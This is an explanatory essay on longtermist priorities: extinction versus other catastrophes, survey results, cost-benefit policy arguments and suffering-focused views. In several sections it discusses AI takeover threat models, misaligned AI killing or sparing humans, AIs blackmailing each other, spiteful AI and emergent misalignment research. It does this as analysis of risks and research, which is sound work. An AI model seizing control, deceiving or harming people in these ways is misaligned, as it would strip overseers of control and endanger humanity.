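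Parfit's view depends on the descendants that survivors of the first war could have. He points out that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of its possible history may lie ahead. If only deaths count, his view looks absurd. With today's population of a little over 8 billion, the first war would leave about 80 million people alive. The second would kill them too, but those extra deaths would be only 1/99 of the deaths in the first.

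Parfit names two groups who should agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret all the future happiness that extinction would prevent. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares more about science, art and progress towards a just world. In all three, the greatest achievements probably lie ahead. Parfit thought ethics without religion had the most room for progress, because few people had studied it systematically before about 1960.

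The argument depends on the survivors of the first war being likely to recover. Suppose they rebuild civilisation with probability p, and the long-term future is worth so much that deaths today barely affect the total. The first war then destroys a share 1 − p of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining p. So killing the survivors is the greater loss only if p is above 50%, and *very much* greater only if recovery is close to certain.

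Parfit also compared extinction only with a disaster that people can recover from. A permanent dictatorship, or an AI takeover with survivors, might, like extinction, deprive humanity of most of its possible future. Someone can accept Parfit's argument and still think one of these is a more urgent problem than extinction.

### What the public thinks

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who gave the expected order then said which difference was greater.

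The researchers also tried four variations. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, the researchers reminded participants to think about the long term and told them that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the last, they told participants that the future would be a utopia, without war, crime or depression, unless everybody died.

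The table gives the share who thought the last step was the bigger one, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
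| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about most people, at least when they are first asked. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences, since more people judged extinction uniquely bad when humanity was sterilised rather than killed, or when they were reminded of those consequences. (The American result for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance.) They also infer that people care how good the future will be, because the promise of utopia raised the share further.

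That last inference is a little shaky. In the reminder, recovery was merely possible, whereas in the utopia version humanity does recover. Some participants may have chosen the first step because they doubted that a world with 80% of its people dead would ever recover, which is a good reason by Parfit's own logic. The utopia version removed that doubt and also improved the future, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change mattered.

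The right-hand column covers only 71 people, whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. Still, the gap between 86% and about 20% is large, and people who work on extinction can expect most strangers to start with a different answer.

People who think extinction is terrible don't necessarily make preventing it their first priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of their American participants agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority, but the question didn't mention any other issues. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

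The median American in the study put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% before preventing extinction deserved to be the top priority. In China the two figures were 15% and 40%. The researchers then tried to lower this threshold by asking some people to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but those people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than other participants did. A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change people's priorities either. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed, though the participants might also just care more about people who are suffering now.

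### Would anything else last as long?

Most arguments within AI safety are between people who give the far future great weight, often called longtermists. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observes that many of them have shifted their focus from extinction to other dangers, particularly extreme concentrations of power, and explains why this is puzzling.

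The effects of almost everything people do fade, often within years and nearly always within millennia. There is no good reason to expect even an excellent law passed today to leave any trace in a trillion years. But if humanity dies out in the next decade, it will still be extinct in a trillion years. Preventing extinction therefore seems to be one of the very few things anyone can do now that would predictably affect the far future.

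Some measures, such as protecting whistleblowers in AI companies, help against most catastrophes. But someone who puts extinction first will spend more on stopping AI-assisted bioweapons. They will also worry more about misaligned AI than about people misusing AI, because human tyrants usually want other humans around and an AI with alien goals might not.

Hutchinson suggests three changes in the world that could justify the shift:

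- Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI wouldn't understand human goals at all, but models now work out what people want from a short, vague prompt.
- AI has progressed at a medium pace, fast enough to outrun governments but slow enough for ambitious people to notice what is coming and plan to control it.
- The US government is more hostile to safety legislation, and less respectful of the separation of powers, than longtermists might have expected at this stage.

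The growing attention to power grabs may also have less respectable causes. The turmoil on OpenAI's board was a vivid reminder that some important people want power. And as AI safety has become a mainstream concern, its advocates have gained allies who find a power grab more believable than extinction. This gives everyone a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to talk about power grabs. Hutchinson now gives the other risks somewhat more priority than before, but worries that this just reflects the general mood.

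Ben Millwood pointed out a flaw in the argument from permanence in a comment on the post. If humanity survives this decade but dies out in the next century, preventing extinction has only delayed it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive nine more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely raises that to ten. The gain is one century, and it would be the same if the constant risk were 1% or 50%.

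Now suppose the risk is 10% this century and one in a million in each century after that. Humanity can expect about 900,000 more centuries, and removing this century's risk adds another 100,000. The long-term case for preventing extinction depends heavily on this "time of perils" view, which holds that risk is high now but will later be very low. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, conceded this in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum.

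The usual reason for expecting extinction risk to fall so far and stay low is that people will settle other star systems, and no single disaster could reach them all. But Millwood notes that this would also give ideas and social structures, including bad ones, "the same shot at immortality" as the species. If distance keeps a plague from spreading between the stars, it may also keep out reformers and liberating armies. Another commenter thinks the first missions to other galaxies could permanently set the values of everything that follows.

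This is a problem for the view that only extinction has permanent effects. Anyone who argues that space settlement would make survival permanent has to explain why it wouldn't make a dictatorship permanent too. Hutchinson replies that later, faster probes might overtake the early ones, so whoever launches first wouldn't necessarily determine the outcome. This possibility weakens the argument that values would last, but it doesn't show that they would fade. Millwood allows that someone could reasonably expect only survival to become permanent, but that expectation needs an argument.

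Work that helps bring about a permanent change doesn't necessarily have a long-term benefit either. Vasco Grilo gives the example of a European ban on keeping hens in battery cages. Even if the ban lasted forever, a campaigner's extra $10,000 might only have brought it forward by a few years, because somebody else would have won it eventually. Similarly, the long-term benefit of work to prevent extinction or dictatorship depends on whether the catastrophe would have happened without that work.

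### What if AI carries on without us?

The philosopher Will MacAskill, who co-wrote *Beyond Existential Risk*, answered Hutchinson by questioning what "extinction" means here. He thinks an AI that took control from humanity would settle the stars in essentially every case, so AI safety has always been mainly about who guides the long-term future rather than whether there will be one.

MacAskill adds that even if an engineered plague killed every human, another species capable of technology would probably evolve before the Earth became uninhabitable. He therefore sees a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth's life from *ever* spreading to the stars, but a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. The second estimate would be lower if it counted only predictable changes, but he thinks the difference is too small to matter.

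To compare the two kinds of event, we need to know how much the second kind changes the future's value, as well as these two probabilities. If the first destroys all of that value, a 1% chance of it reduces the value by 1% in expectation. A 50% chance of an event that reduces the value by 2% has the same expected loss. So on MacAskill's numbers, the second kind is the bigger problem if such events typically make the future more than 2% worse, which is a low bar. But some of them will make the future better, and people have to be able to tell which.

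The first number is also less certain than it looks. In Tremlett's symposium a year earlier, MacAskill had loosely guessed a 1–5% chance that the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth becomes inevitable this century. Mogensen doubts that evolution would produce a second technological species, because the kind of culture that accumulates knowledge over generations may have been a fluke. If so, an engineered pandemic could well end intelligent life from Earth for good, and people who want to prevent total extinction should probably work on biological risks rather than AI.

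A bigger question is whether an AI civilisation would be worth anything. Fin Moorhouse, who has written with MacAskill, put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, because he struggles to imagine an AI catastrophe that leaves no AI behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance of extinction at about 90% without one. He expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out the biosphere, and doubts that the AI itself would count as life or matter morally. Some of the gap comes from different forecasts of AI takeover, but even if the two agreed about what the AIs would do, they could still disagree about whether to call it extinction.

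The same ambiguity affected the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025). Readers used a scale to vote on whether extra work should go to making "our" extinction less likely or to improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" as intelligent life from Earth, including AI. Under that definition, someone who thinks stopping a misaligned AI is the most important job in the world could vote against prioritising extinction prevention, and at least one voter did. Another ignored the footnote and voted on the ordinary meaning. Tremlett, who ran the event, said he had meant a world of unconscious machines to count as extinction.

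The voters were also self-selected readers of one forum, so their votes would have been weak evidence of what people in AI safety think even if the question had been clearer. Their comments are more useful because they show how people who want much the same work can give opposite answers to a question about extinction.

### How many people would survive a takeover

MacAskill also thinks that most humans would survive losing control to AI. He puts the chance that the human species continues past 2100 after such a takeover at over 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more. He accepts the famous line that humans are made of atoms an AI could use for something else, but says "we're really not many atoms at all". Civilisation today uses about one part in 10 trillion of the resources available in the solar system, so an AI with the slightest reason to keep some people alive, such as nostalgia, scientific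 curiosity or an old promise, could do so with a tiny share of those resources.

Ryan Greenblatt is more pessimistic in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He expects a misaligned takeover to kill a large fraction of people, but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. Levin disagrees in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expecting either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. Levin thinks humans would fight back, and so doubts that an AI would kill them gradually and by accident while covering the planet with factories. A commenter on Hutchinson's post likewise finds a death rate of around 35% hard to believe and thinks under 5% or over 95% is more plausible, even in a violent takeover.

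Greenblatt says that, on typical worldviews, none of this should have much effect on what people work on. For example, he says it probably shouldn't matter a great deal whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation, or whether the chance that it causes extinction is 10% or 90%.

Whether he is right depends on why someone fears a takeover. Suppose the chance of one is 20%. For someone who cares only about human extinction, moving from Greenblatt's lower figure to his higher one raises the risk of extinction from 2% to 18%, which could easily change their priorities. For someone who cares about the number of deaths, the expected toll rises from about 400 million to about 1.5 billion. But for someone who thinks humanity loses its future as soon as it loses control, the difference barely matters, because the AI controls the galaxy in both cases.

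Many people in AI safety are in the last group, even though they talk about extinction. If MacAskill or Greenblatt is right, "AI will probably kill everyone" poorly describes what these people fear, and someone who took it literally could greatly underestimate the problem. People who care specifically about human survival should then give less weight to preventing AI takeover and more to preventing pandemics and war.

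### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill makes the wider case against putting survival first in Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025). The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, multiplies two numbers. "Surviving" is the probability that we avoid a near-worthless future this century, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if we do, as a percentage of the best we could feasibly achieve.

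value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 8% of the best one in expectation. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, and leaving the risk alone, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The second problem is therefore 36 times as big. In general, the ratio is

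S × (1 − F) / ((1 − S) × F)

where S is Surviving and F is Flourishing. At 99% and 1% it is nearly 10,000. It equals 1 when S and F are the same, so whichever number is further from 100% marks the bigger problem.

Nobody can solve either problem completely, so MacAskill also compares small improvements. If Surviving starts at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, an extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as an extra point of Surviving. He adds an argument from the economist Philip Trammell that preventing extinction is less valuable than it seems, because a humanity that only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated and vulnerable, and its future is probably worse than average.

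*Introducing Better Futures* counts a misaligned AI takeover as a failure to survive, but in the reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill counts it among the events that change the future's value, because the AI survives. So the factor of 36 supports working on things other than takeover, while the comparison of under 1% with over 50% partly supports working on takeover. Neither classification is a mistake, but a reader who combines the two arguments will count takeover on both sides.

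The factor of 36 also depends almost entirely on Flourishing being low. If a surviving civilisation would achieve 90% of what is possible, the same formula gives 0.44, and survival becomes the bigger problem. The right estimate of Flourishing depends partly on values. MacAskill uses the term "Common-sense Eutopia" for a peaceful society of free and very happy people who have restored the Earth to a natural paradise but never leave the solar system. Most people would consider this a magnificent success. But about 10²² stars are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, this society has achieved less than one part in 10²² of what it could have.

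In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill himself found it hard to accept that value is proportional to size. If it is, a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a Eutopia 20 times as large is better than having the ordinary Eutopia for certain. He thinks choosing the gamble would be a problem, but says the alternatives, on which extra size matters less and less, also have serious problems. People who reject the gamble lose one of the strongest reasons for thinking that Flourishing is as low as 10%, though they don't have to think it is high, because the future could fall short in many other ways.

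### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is tractability, which is why he claims only that Flourishing is in the same range of priority as Surviving. The work he thinks could be useful includes preventing concentrations of human power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values, and making better decisions about who gets to use space and what rights digital beings have. It is much less clear what success would look like in this work than in, say, stopping a pandemic.

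In Mogensen's version of the objection, extinction is permanent, but a society that adopts excellent values today may drop them in a century unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely or keep rulers alive, and because whoever holds a star system may be able to defend it against anyone. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. Neither gave much evidence, and the whole dispute between extinction and other catastrophes could depend on whether lock-in or extinction is more likely.

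MacAskill's best argument is that work on improving the future could become tractable, as work on AI takeover did. About ten years ago, he recalls, work on takeover seemed hopelessly speculative, there were almost no organisations to join or fund, and he was very sceptical that anyone could make progress. Years of basic research and new organisations changed that, and there are now dozens of good places to work. But this is a single success story from someone who was there, and plenty of speculative fields have stayed speculative. It is a better reason to pay some people to find out whether progress is possible, which MacAskill also recommends, than to move half the field to this work.

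Neglectedness supports MacAskill's view. He estimates that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentrations of power. He cites a small survey from February 2026 as evidence of the recent shift, and he thinks some of that shift is a correction. He also expects governments to spend heavily on preventing mass death once the danger is obvious, because voters don't want to die, whereas hardly any voters care what happens to distant galaxies.

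In the same discussion, Tyler John, a philosopher who advises donors, more cynically described efforts to change the long-term trajectory as "just longterm power grabs" by people with particular values. The worry is fair, because almost everyone benefits from not dying in a pandemic, whatever they believe, while a campaign to improve the values of the future has to start from somebody's idea of improvement. MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes its big decisions slowly and thoughtfully. That would help if people can agree on who counts as thoughtful.

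### From 50 deaths to 5 billion

Lawmakers use the word "catastrophic" for events much smaller than extinction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law.

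Human extinction would involve about 160 million times as many deaths as California's threshold. Even the threshold of 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković proposed for a global catastrophe is 200,000 times as high as California's. A law that covers 51 deaths also covers 8 billion, and the precautions may be the same, so the low threshold doesn't mean that the legislators care more about small disasters. But both definitions are based on deaths and financial damage, so a bloodless coup carried out with obedient AI could permanently end democracy and still fall outside them.

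In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing events that kill at least 5 billion people, even if future generations don't matter at all. If they are right, people can support much of the same policy even if they disagree about Parfit's claim that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99%.

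They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

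They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it cuts the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when it decides on safety rules, which makes the benefit about $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

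Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and healthcare to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and build underground colonies with residents trained to restart civilisation. But voters would throw out a government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley argue that the policies justified by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as these more extreme ones.

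The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The only argument for it is that such a small reduction seems easy to achieve. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it removes 0.062 percentage points, or about one thirtieth of the estimated risk. If Ord's numbers are ten times too high, it would have to remove a third of the risk to break even, which is far less plausible.

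Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and AI safety and governance for up to $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by one chance in 65,000. The pandemic measures can also be justified without any assumptions about extinction. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Preventing a fifth of them would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

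Christopher Clay and Tremlett object to using the value of a statistical life in this way at all. Governments spend very different amounts to save a life in air travel and in disease prevention, and Tremlett argues that the figure makes little sense outside the much smaller trade-offs officials designed it for. The objection is reasonable, but the right figure could be higher as well as lower. People might well pay more per life to prevent the deaths of everyone they know than to prevent a few more car crashes.

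A problem specific to AI is that Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's 10% as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths, when it is his estimate for existential catastrophe, which doesn't have to kill anybody. If a takeover would kill only a quarter of humanity in expectation, the life-saving benefit of preventing one falls by more than half, and if most people survive, as MacAskill expects, it falls much further. So estimates of how many people would die matter a lot to a government that counts lives, even though they hardly matter to someone who fears losing the future. The benefits of an AI budget of only $10 billion would probably still far exceed its cost. But the same method gives almost no value to preventing a permanent dictatorship that kills few people.

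The claim that cost-benefit analysis would achieve "almost as much" as a longtermist policy is the kind of convergence Lewis warned about, but Shulman and Thornley give reasons for it. The best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of new pathogens, also save lives cheaply in the near term. Once governments have paid for those, further measures achieve less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either probability lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but halving the other afterwards lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

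That calculation is sound, but the second measure still halves the remaining risk. Someone who thinks extinction would prevent trillions of good lives will strongly want it, even if it is too expensive to pass any cost-benefit test. The two policies also give nuclear war different priority. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely as one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, so nuclear war ranks higher for a government that counts deaths than for a longtermist.

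Shulman and Thornley would have the government address the remaining concerns to the extent that voters are willing to pay for it. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges that help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them without ignoring anyone's preferences. The same approach could in principle fund the protection of democracy in the far future. Shulman and Thornley hope longtermists can increase people's willingness to pay, and cite the jump from 23% to 50% when Schubert and colleagues reminded people of the long term. Experiments by Coleman and colleagues are a reason for caution, because participants changed their stated threshold for putting extinction first but ranked it against schools and hospitals just as before. However, asking people to pay $5 a year is a much smaller request than asking them to make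 preventing extinction their top priority.

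## Why do people focused on suffering set different priorities?

People who argue for preventing extinction mostly assume that a surviving civilisation would be good. Some people in AI safety doubt this, or think that what happens to the worst-off beings in that civilisation matters more than whether it exists. They most want to avoid s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth so far.

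Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote an early definition of s-risks, sorts moral views by what they imply people should work on. In practice, downside-focused views imply mainly trying to make very bad futures less likely, while upside-focused views imply mainly trying to bring about very good ones, such as a flourishing civilisation that fills many galaxies.

The words "in practice" matter because the category depends on a person's factual beliefs as well as their values. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight is upside-focused if they think creating vast happiness is easier than preventing vast suffering. If new evidence convinced them of the opposite, they would become downside-focused without changing their values.

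### The values behind each view

Classical utilitarians are usually upside-focused, and so are people who care most about a large civilisation lasting for a very long time. Even someone who cares only about people alive today can be upside-focused if they expect technology to give those people extremely long and happy lives.

Most downside-focused people think it isn't especially valuable to bring extra happy beings into existence. They have various reasons:

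- Negative-leaning utilitarians give suffering more weight than happiness.
- Tranquilists think a mind that doesn't want anything to change is already in a perfect state, so bliss would be no improvement.
- Antifrustrationists think a frustrated desire is bad, but that creating a desire and satisfying it is no better than never creating it.
- Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.
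- Believers in the "Asymmetry" think it is bad to create a miserable being, but at best neutral to create a happy one.

Michael St. Jules writes in the *Discussion Thread* (2025) for the EA Forum's debate on extinction that he sees no value in bringing future beings into existence for their own sake. He therefore thinks preventing extinction mainly helps the billions of people who would otherwise die. But if humanity survives, an astronomical number of beings could fare well or badly, and he puts them first because of their number.

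Upside-focused people object to forgoing an enormous number of happy lives just to prevent some suffering, while downside-focused people object to letting some beings suffer horribly so that others can have wonderful lives.

Between these positions, a lot depends on how much more important someone considers reducing suffering than creating happiness. Gloor roughly guesses that a utilitarian is clearly downside-focused if they consider reducing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. At lower ratios, the answer depends on details. Many people would say that the worst pain they can imagine is much stronger than the greatest pleasure, but this may be an accident of evolution. Natural selection would have favored limits on animals' ability to give themselves endless pleasure, but not on their ability to give themselves endless pain, which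 they had little inclination to do. If so, future technology might make happiness as intense as suffering. Others think that creating happiness, however intense, could never be as urgent as relieving agony, and it isn't clear that any discovery about brains would change their minds.

### Four futures

Gloor compares four possible futures, all lasting equally long:

- In business as usual, the Earth stays as it is, with its poverty, disease, factory farms and suffering wild animals, and nothing spreads into space.
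- In astronomical suffering, a civilisation settles space and fills it with miserable beings. Nine in ten suffer moderately, one in ten suffers severely or unbearably, and hardly anyone is happy.
- In a small paradise, everyone on Earth is always happy, and nobody leaves.
- In an astronomical paradise, the same happiness fills as many galaxies as possible.

Some invented numbers can show which gap between futures is largest on each view. Suppose business as usual contains one unit of suffering (ignoring its happiness) and astronomical suffering contains a million. A small paradise contains one unit of happiness. An astronomical paradise contains ten million, because its builders try to make it as good as possible, whereas most victims of astronomical suffering suffer only moderately. The table gives the rounded value of each improvement.

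| Improvement | If suffering and happiness count equally | If suffering counts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| From astronomical suffering to business as usual | 1 million | 100 million |
| From business as usual to a small paradise | 2 | 101 |
| From a small to an astronomical paradise | 10 million | 10 million |

So the upside-focused person sees the largest gap between the two paradises, while the downside-focused person sees it between astronomical suffering and everything else. By comparison, neither cares much about turning today's world into a small paradise.

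That last result surprises many people who want to reduce suffering, but Gloor's example shows why ending all the suffering on Earth might not be the best thing they could do. Suppose business as usual and astronomical suffering each have a 10% chance of happening. A project that turned every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent 10% of one unit of suffering, or 0.1 units in expectation. A project that cut the chance of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9%, with business as usual in its place, would prevent 1% of a million units, or about 10,000. The second project does about 100,000 times as much good, and it would still do more good than the first as long as astronomical suffering were more than 11 times as bad as business as usual.

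The example assumes that someone can lower the chance by a percentage point. If they can lower it by only one in a hundred million, the first project is ten times better. A common objection to work on s-risks is that nobody can predict which actions today will reduce suffering in the distant future. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that people may only need to predict which long-lasting state the world will soon enter, such as control by an AI with fixed goals, and which of those states is more likely to lead to great suffering. That is easier to forecast, though the center concedes that it could still be very hard.

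Forecasts can also change a person's priorities. Suppose the person who counts happiness and suffering equally could use the same amount of work to either cut the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point or raise the chance of an astronomical paradise by a twentieth of a point. Preventing suffering would be worth 10,000 units and building paradise about 5,000, so this person should work on preventing suffering, even though the gap between the paradises is ten times as large.

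Gloor thinks a nearly ideal future in space is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which people or machines settle space with much less happiness. But futures as bad as astronomical suffering are also very rare in his forecast. Most futures contain both happiness and suffering, and people disagree most about how to judge these. One example is a flawed paradise in which 99% of beings are very happy and 1% are always miserable. An upside-focused person would probably consider it a triumph. With these numbers, someone who counts suffering 100 times as much as happiness would rate it slightly below zero, and someone who counts it 1,000 times as much would consider it a disaster.

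### Why preventing extinction looks less attractive

Extinction contains neither suffering nor happiness, so it scores zero on this scale. Somebody who counts suffering 100 times as much as happiness would therefore rank it above business as usual and far above astronomical suffering. Upside-focused people can also agree that a hellish future would be worse than extinction, but they disagree with downside-focused people about how much suffering a future can contain and still be worth having.

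Gloor's main point is that the known universe contains very little suffering compared with what it could contain. If humanity dies out and nobody else settles space, that won't change. A surviving humanity could create much more suffering by spreading wildlife to other planets or building vast numbers of digital workers that feel pain. It might also help suffering beings elsewhere, but since the universe looks empty, Gloor thinks humanity could add more suffering than it could relieve.

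It doesn't follow that preventing nuclear war or pandemics increases suffering. Most such disasters would leave survivors, and Gloor estimates an 80–93% chance that they would only delay space settlement. The rebuilt civilisation might have crueller values or more arms races than ours. Let q be the chance of recovery and k the amount of future suffering expected from the rebuilt civilisation, as a multiple of the amount expected from ours. Preventing the disaster then reduces long-term suffering if

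q × k > 1

With q at 93%, the rebuilt civilisation would have to be about 8% worse than ours to make prevention worthwhile on these grounds, and with q at 80% it would have to be 25% worse. Gloor thinks it would probably be worse, but tentatively guesses that it wouldn't be worse by enough. That guess could easily be wrong, because 8% is a small difference and nobody can estimate k that precisely. The guess also leaves out the suffering of the people who live through the disaster.

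Gloor firmly opposes *increasing* the risk of extinction, partly because other people care so much about survival, and morality includes respecting their goals as well as reducing suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, who also prioritizes reducing suffering, adds that any attempt to do so would badly discredit the cause and could lead to a disaster that some people survive. So downside-focused people mostly want to spend their own time and money on work other than preventing extinction.

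### Why AI alignment is different

A pandemic that killed everyone might leave space empty, but a misaligned AI would probably settle it, since almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources. If it didn't care about suffering, it would create suffering minds whenever they were even slightly useful. These minds might be robot overseers and scientists, parts of a larger AI that learn through something like pain, or the inhabitants of detailed simulations of evolution. It could also fight or blackmail other AIs.

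An AI with compassionate goals might still run simulations, but it would accept less detailed ones, or slightly less efficient workers, to avoid creating pain. This gives people focused on suffering a strong reason to support alignment.

People focused on suffering worry most about a near miss, in which developers get an AI's goals almost right. An AI that only wants paperclips has no particular interest in minds. But if an AI is supposed to create as many happy minds as possible and has a slightly wrong idea of happiness, some of the minds it creates might be miserable. Developers might also give an AI a permanent definition of suffering that leaves out the digital equivalent of insects. And an AI that shares human values would be a good target for blackmail, because a rival could threaten to do things that humans would hate.

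Gloor expects most near misses to involve no more suffering than an ordinary misaligned AI would cause, though the worst could involve much more. Gloor judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused people if researchers ignore near misses, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. Some of the precautions are also popular with people who have other priorities, such as making AI systems corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down, and not trying to write all of human values into an early system.

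In a later essay for alignment researchers, Gloor argued that the overall effect of their work on s-risks matters less than it seems. AI companies would try to align their systems even if every researcher worried about catastrophe resigned, so one more researcher has little effect on the number of near misses. It should therefore be possible to combine alignment research with work aimed directly at s-risks and reduce both dangers.

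### What s-risk researchers work on

The best-known proposal for avoiding near misses is "hyperexistential separation", which means keeping the design of an AI far away from any design that would produce the worst outcomes. Suppose an AI contains a complete and accurate description of human values and is designed to maximise them. One flipped sign in the code could make it minimise them instead, which might be the worst possible future. An AI designed only for a limited task contains no such description, so the same mistake would do less damage.

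Supporters argue that researchers should follow this principle whether alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, several methods will probably work, and people can choose the one with the least horrible failures. If it is very hard, a catastrophe is likely anyway, and people can at least avoid desperate last-minute schemes that might end in something worse than extinction. This argument leaves out the middle case, in which only one method has a good chance of working and that method is risky. Upside-focused and downside-focused people could then disagree sharply about whether to use it.

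Research on s-risks also gives more attention to conflict between AI systems than most alignment research, which studies how one AI relates to the people who built it. The Center on Long-Term Risk mostly studies how several powerful AIs might interact, because threats and wars between them could cause enormous suffering even if each AI did what its owner wanted.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes two main projects. One is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. For example, two AIs might agree that if their talks fail, they will simulate a war and divide the resources according to the result instead of fighting. Neither gives up any bargaining power, and both avoid the destruction. The center is drafting policies for AI companies that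 would make their systems more likely to bargain this way. It is also studying why AI systems might not do so by default, and when attempts to encourage them could backfire.

The other project is about malicious personas in language models. Researchers at the center helped write the original paper on emergent misalignment, which found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious much more broadly. They also led work on a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it in other situations. OpenAI and Anthropic have done follow-up work on emergent misalignment, so at least some research on s-risks is useful to people with other priorities.

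A third line of work, still unpublished, concerns spite. In a constant-sum game such as chess, one player's loss is always the other's gain, so an AI that trains on these games might learn to value its opponent's losses for their own sake. An ordinary misaligned AI might hurt people because they are in its way, but a spiteful one would hurt them even if that left it somewhat worse off. People who fear astronomical suffering have a very strong reason to distinguish the two, while people who rank dangers by how likely they are to cause extinction have little reason to.

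Few people work on s-risks, though nobody seems to have published a headcount. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on each of many other risks, but doesn't give a number for s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk, one of the main organisations in the area, took four summer fellows in 2025 and lost its executive director and research director that year. It was trying to raise $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. The Center announced another summer fellowship in March 2026, according to the EA Forum's *S-risk* page.

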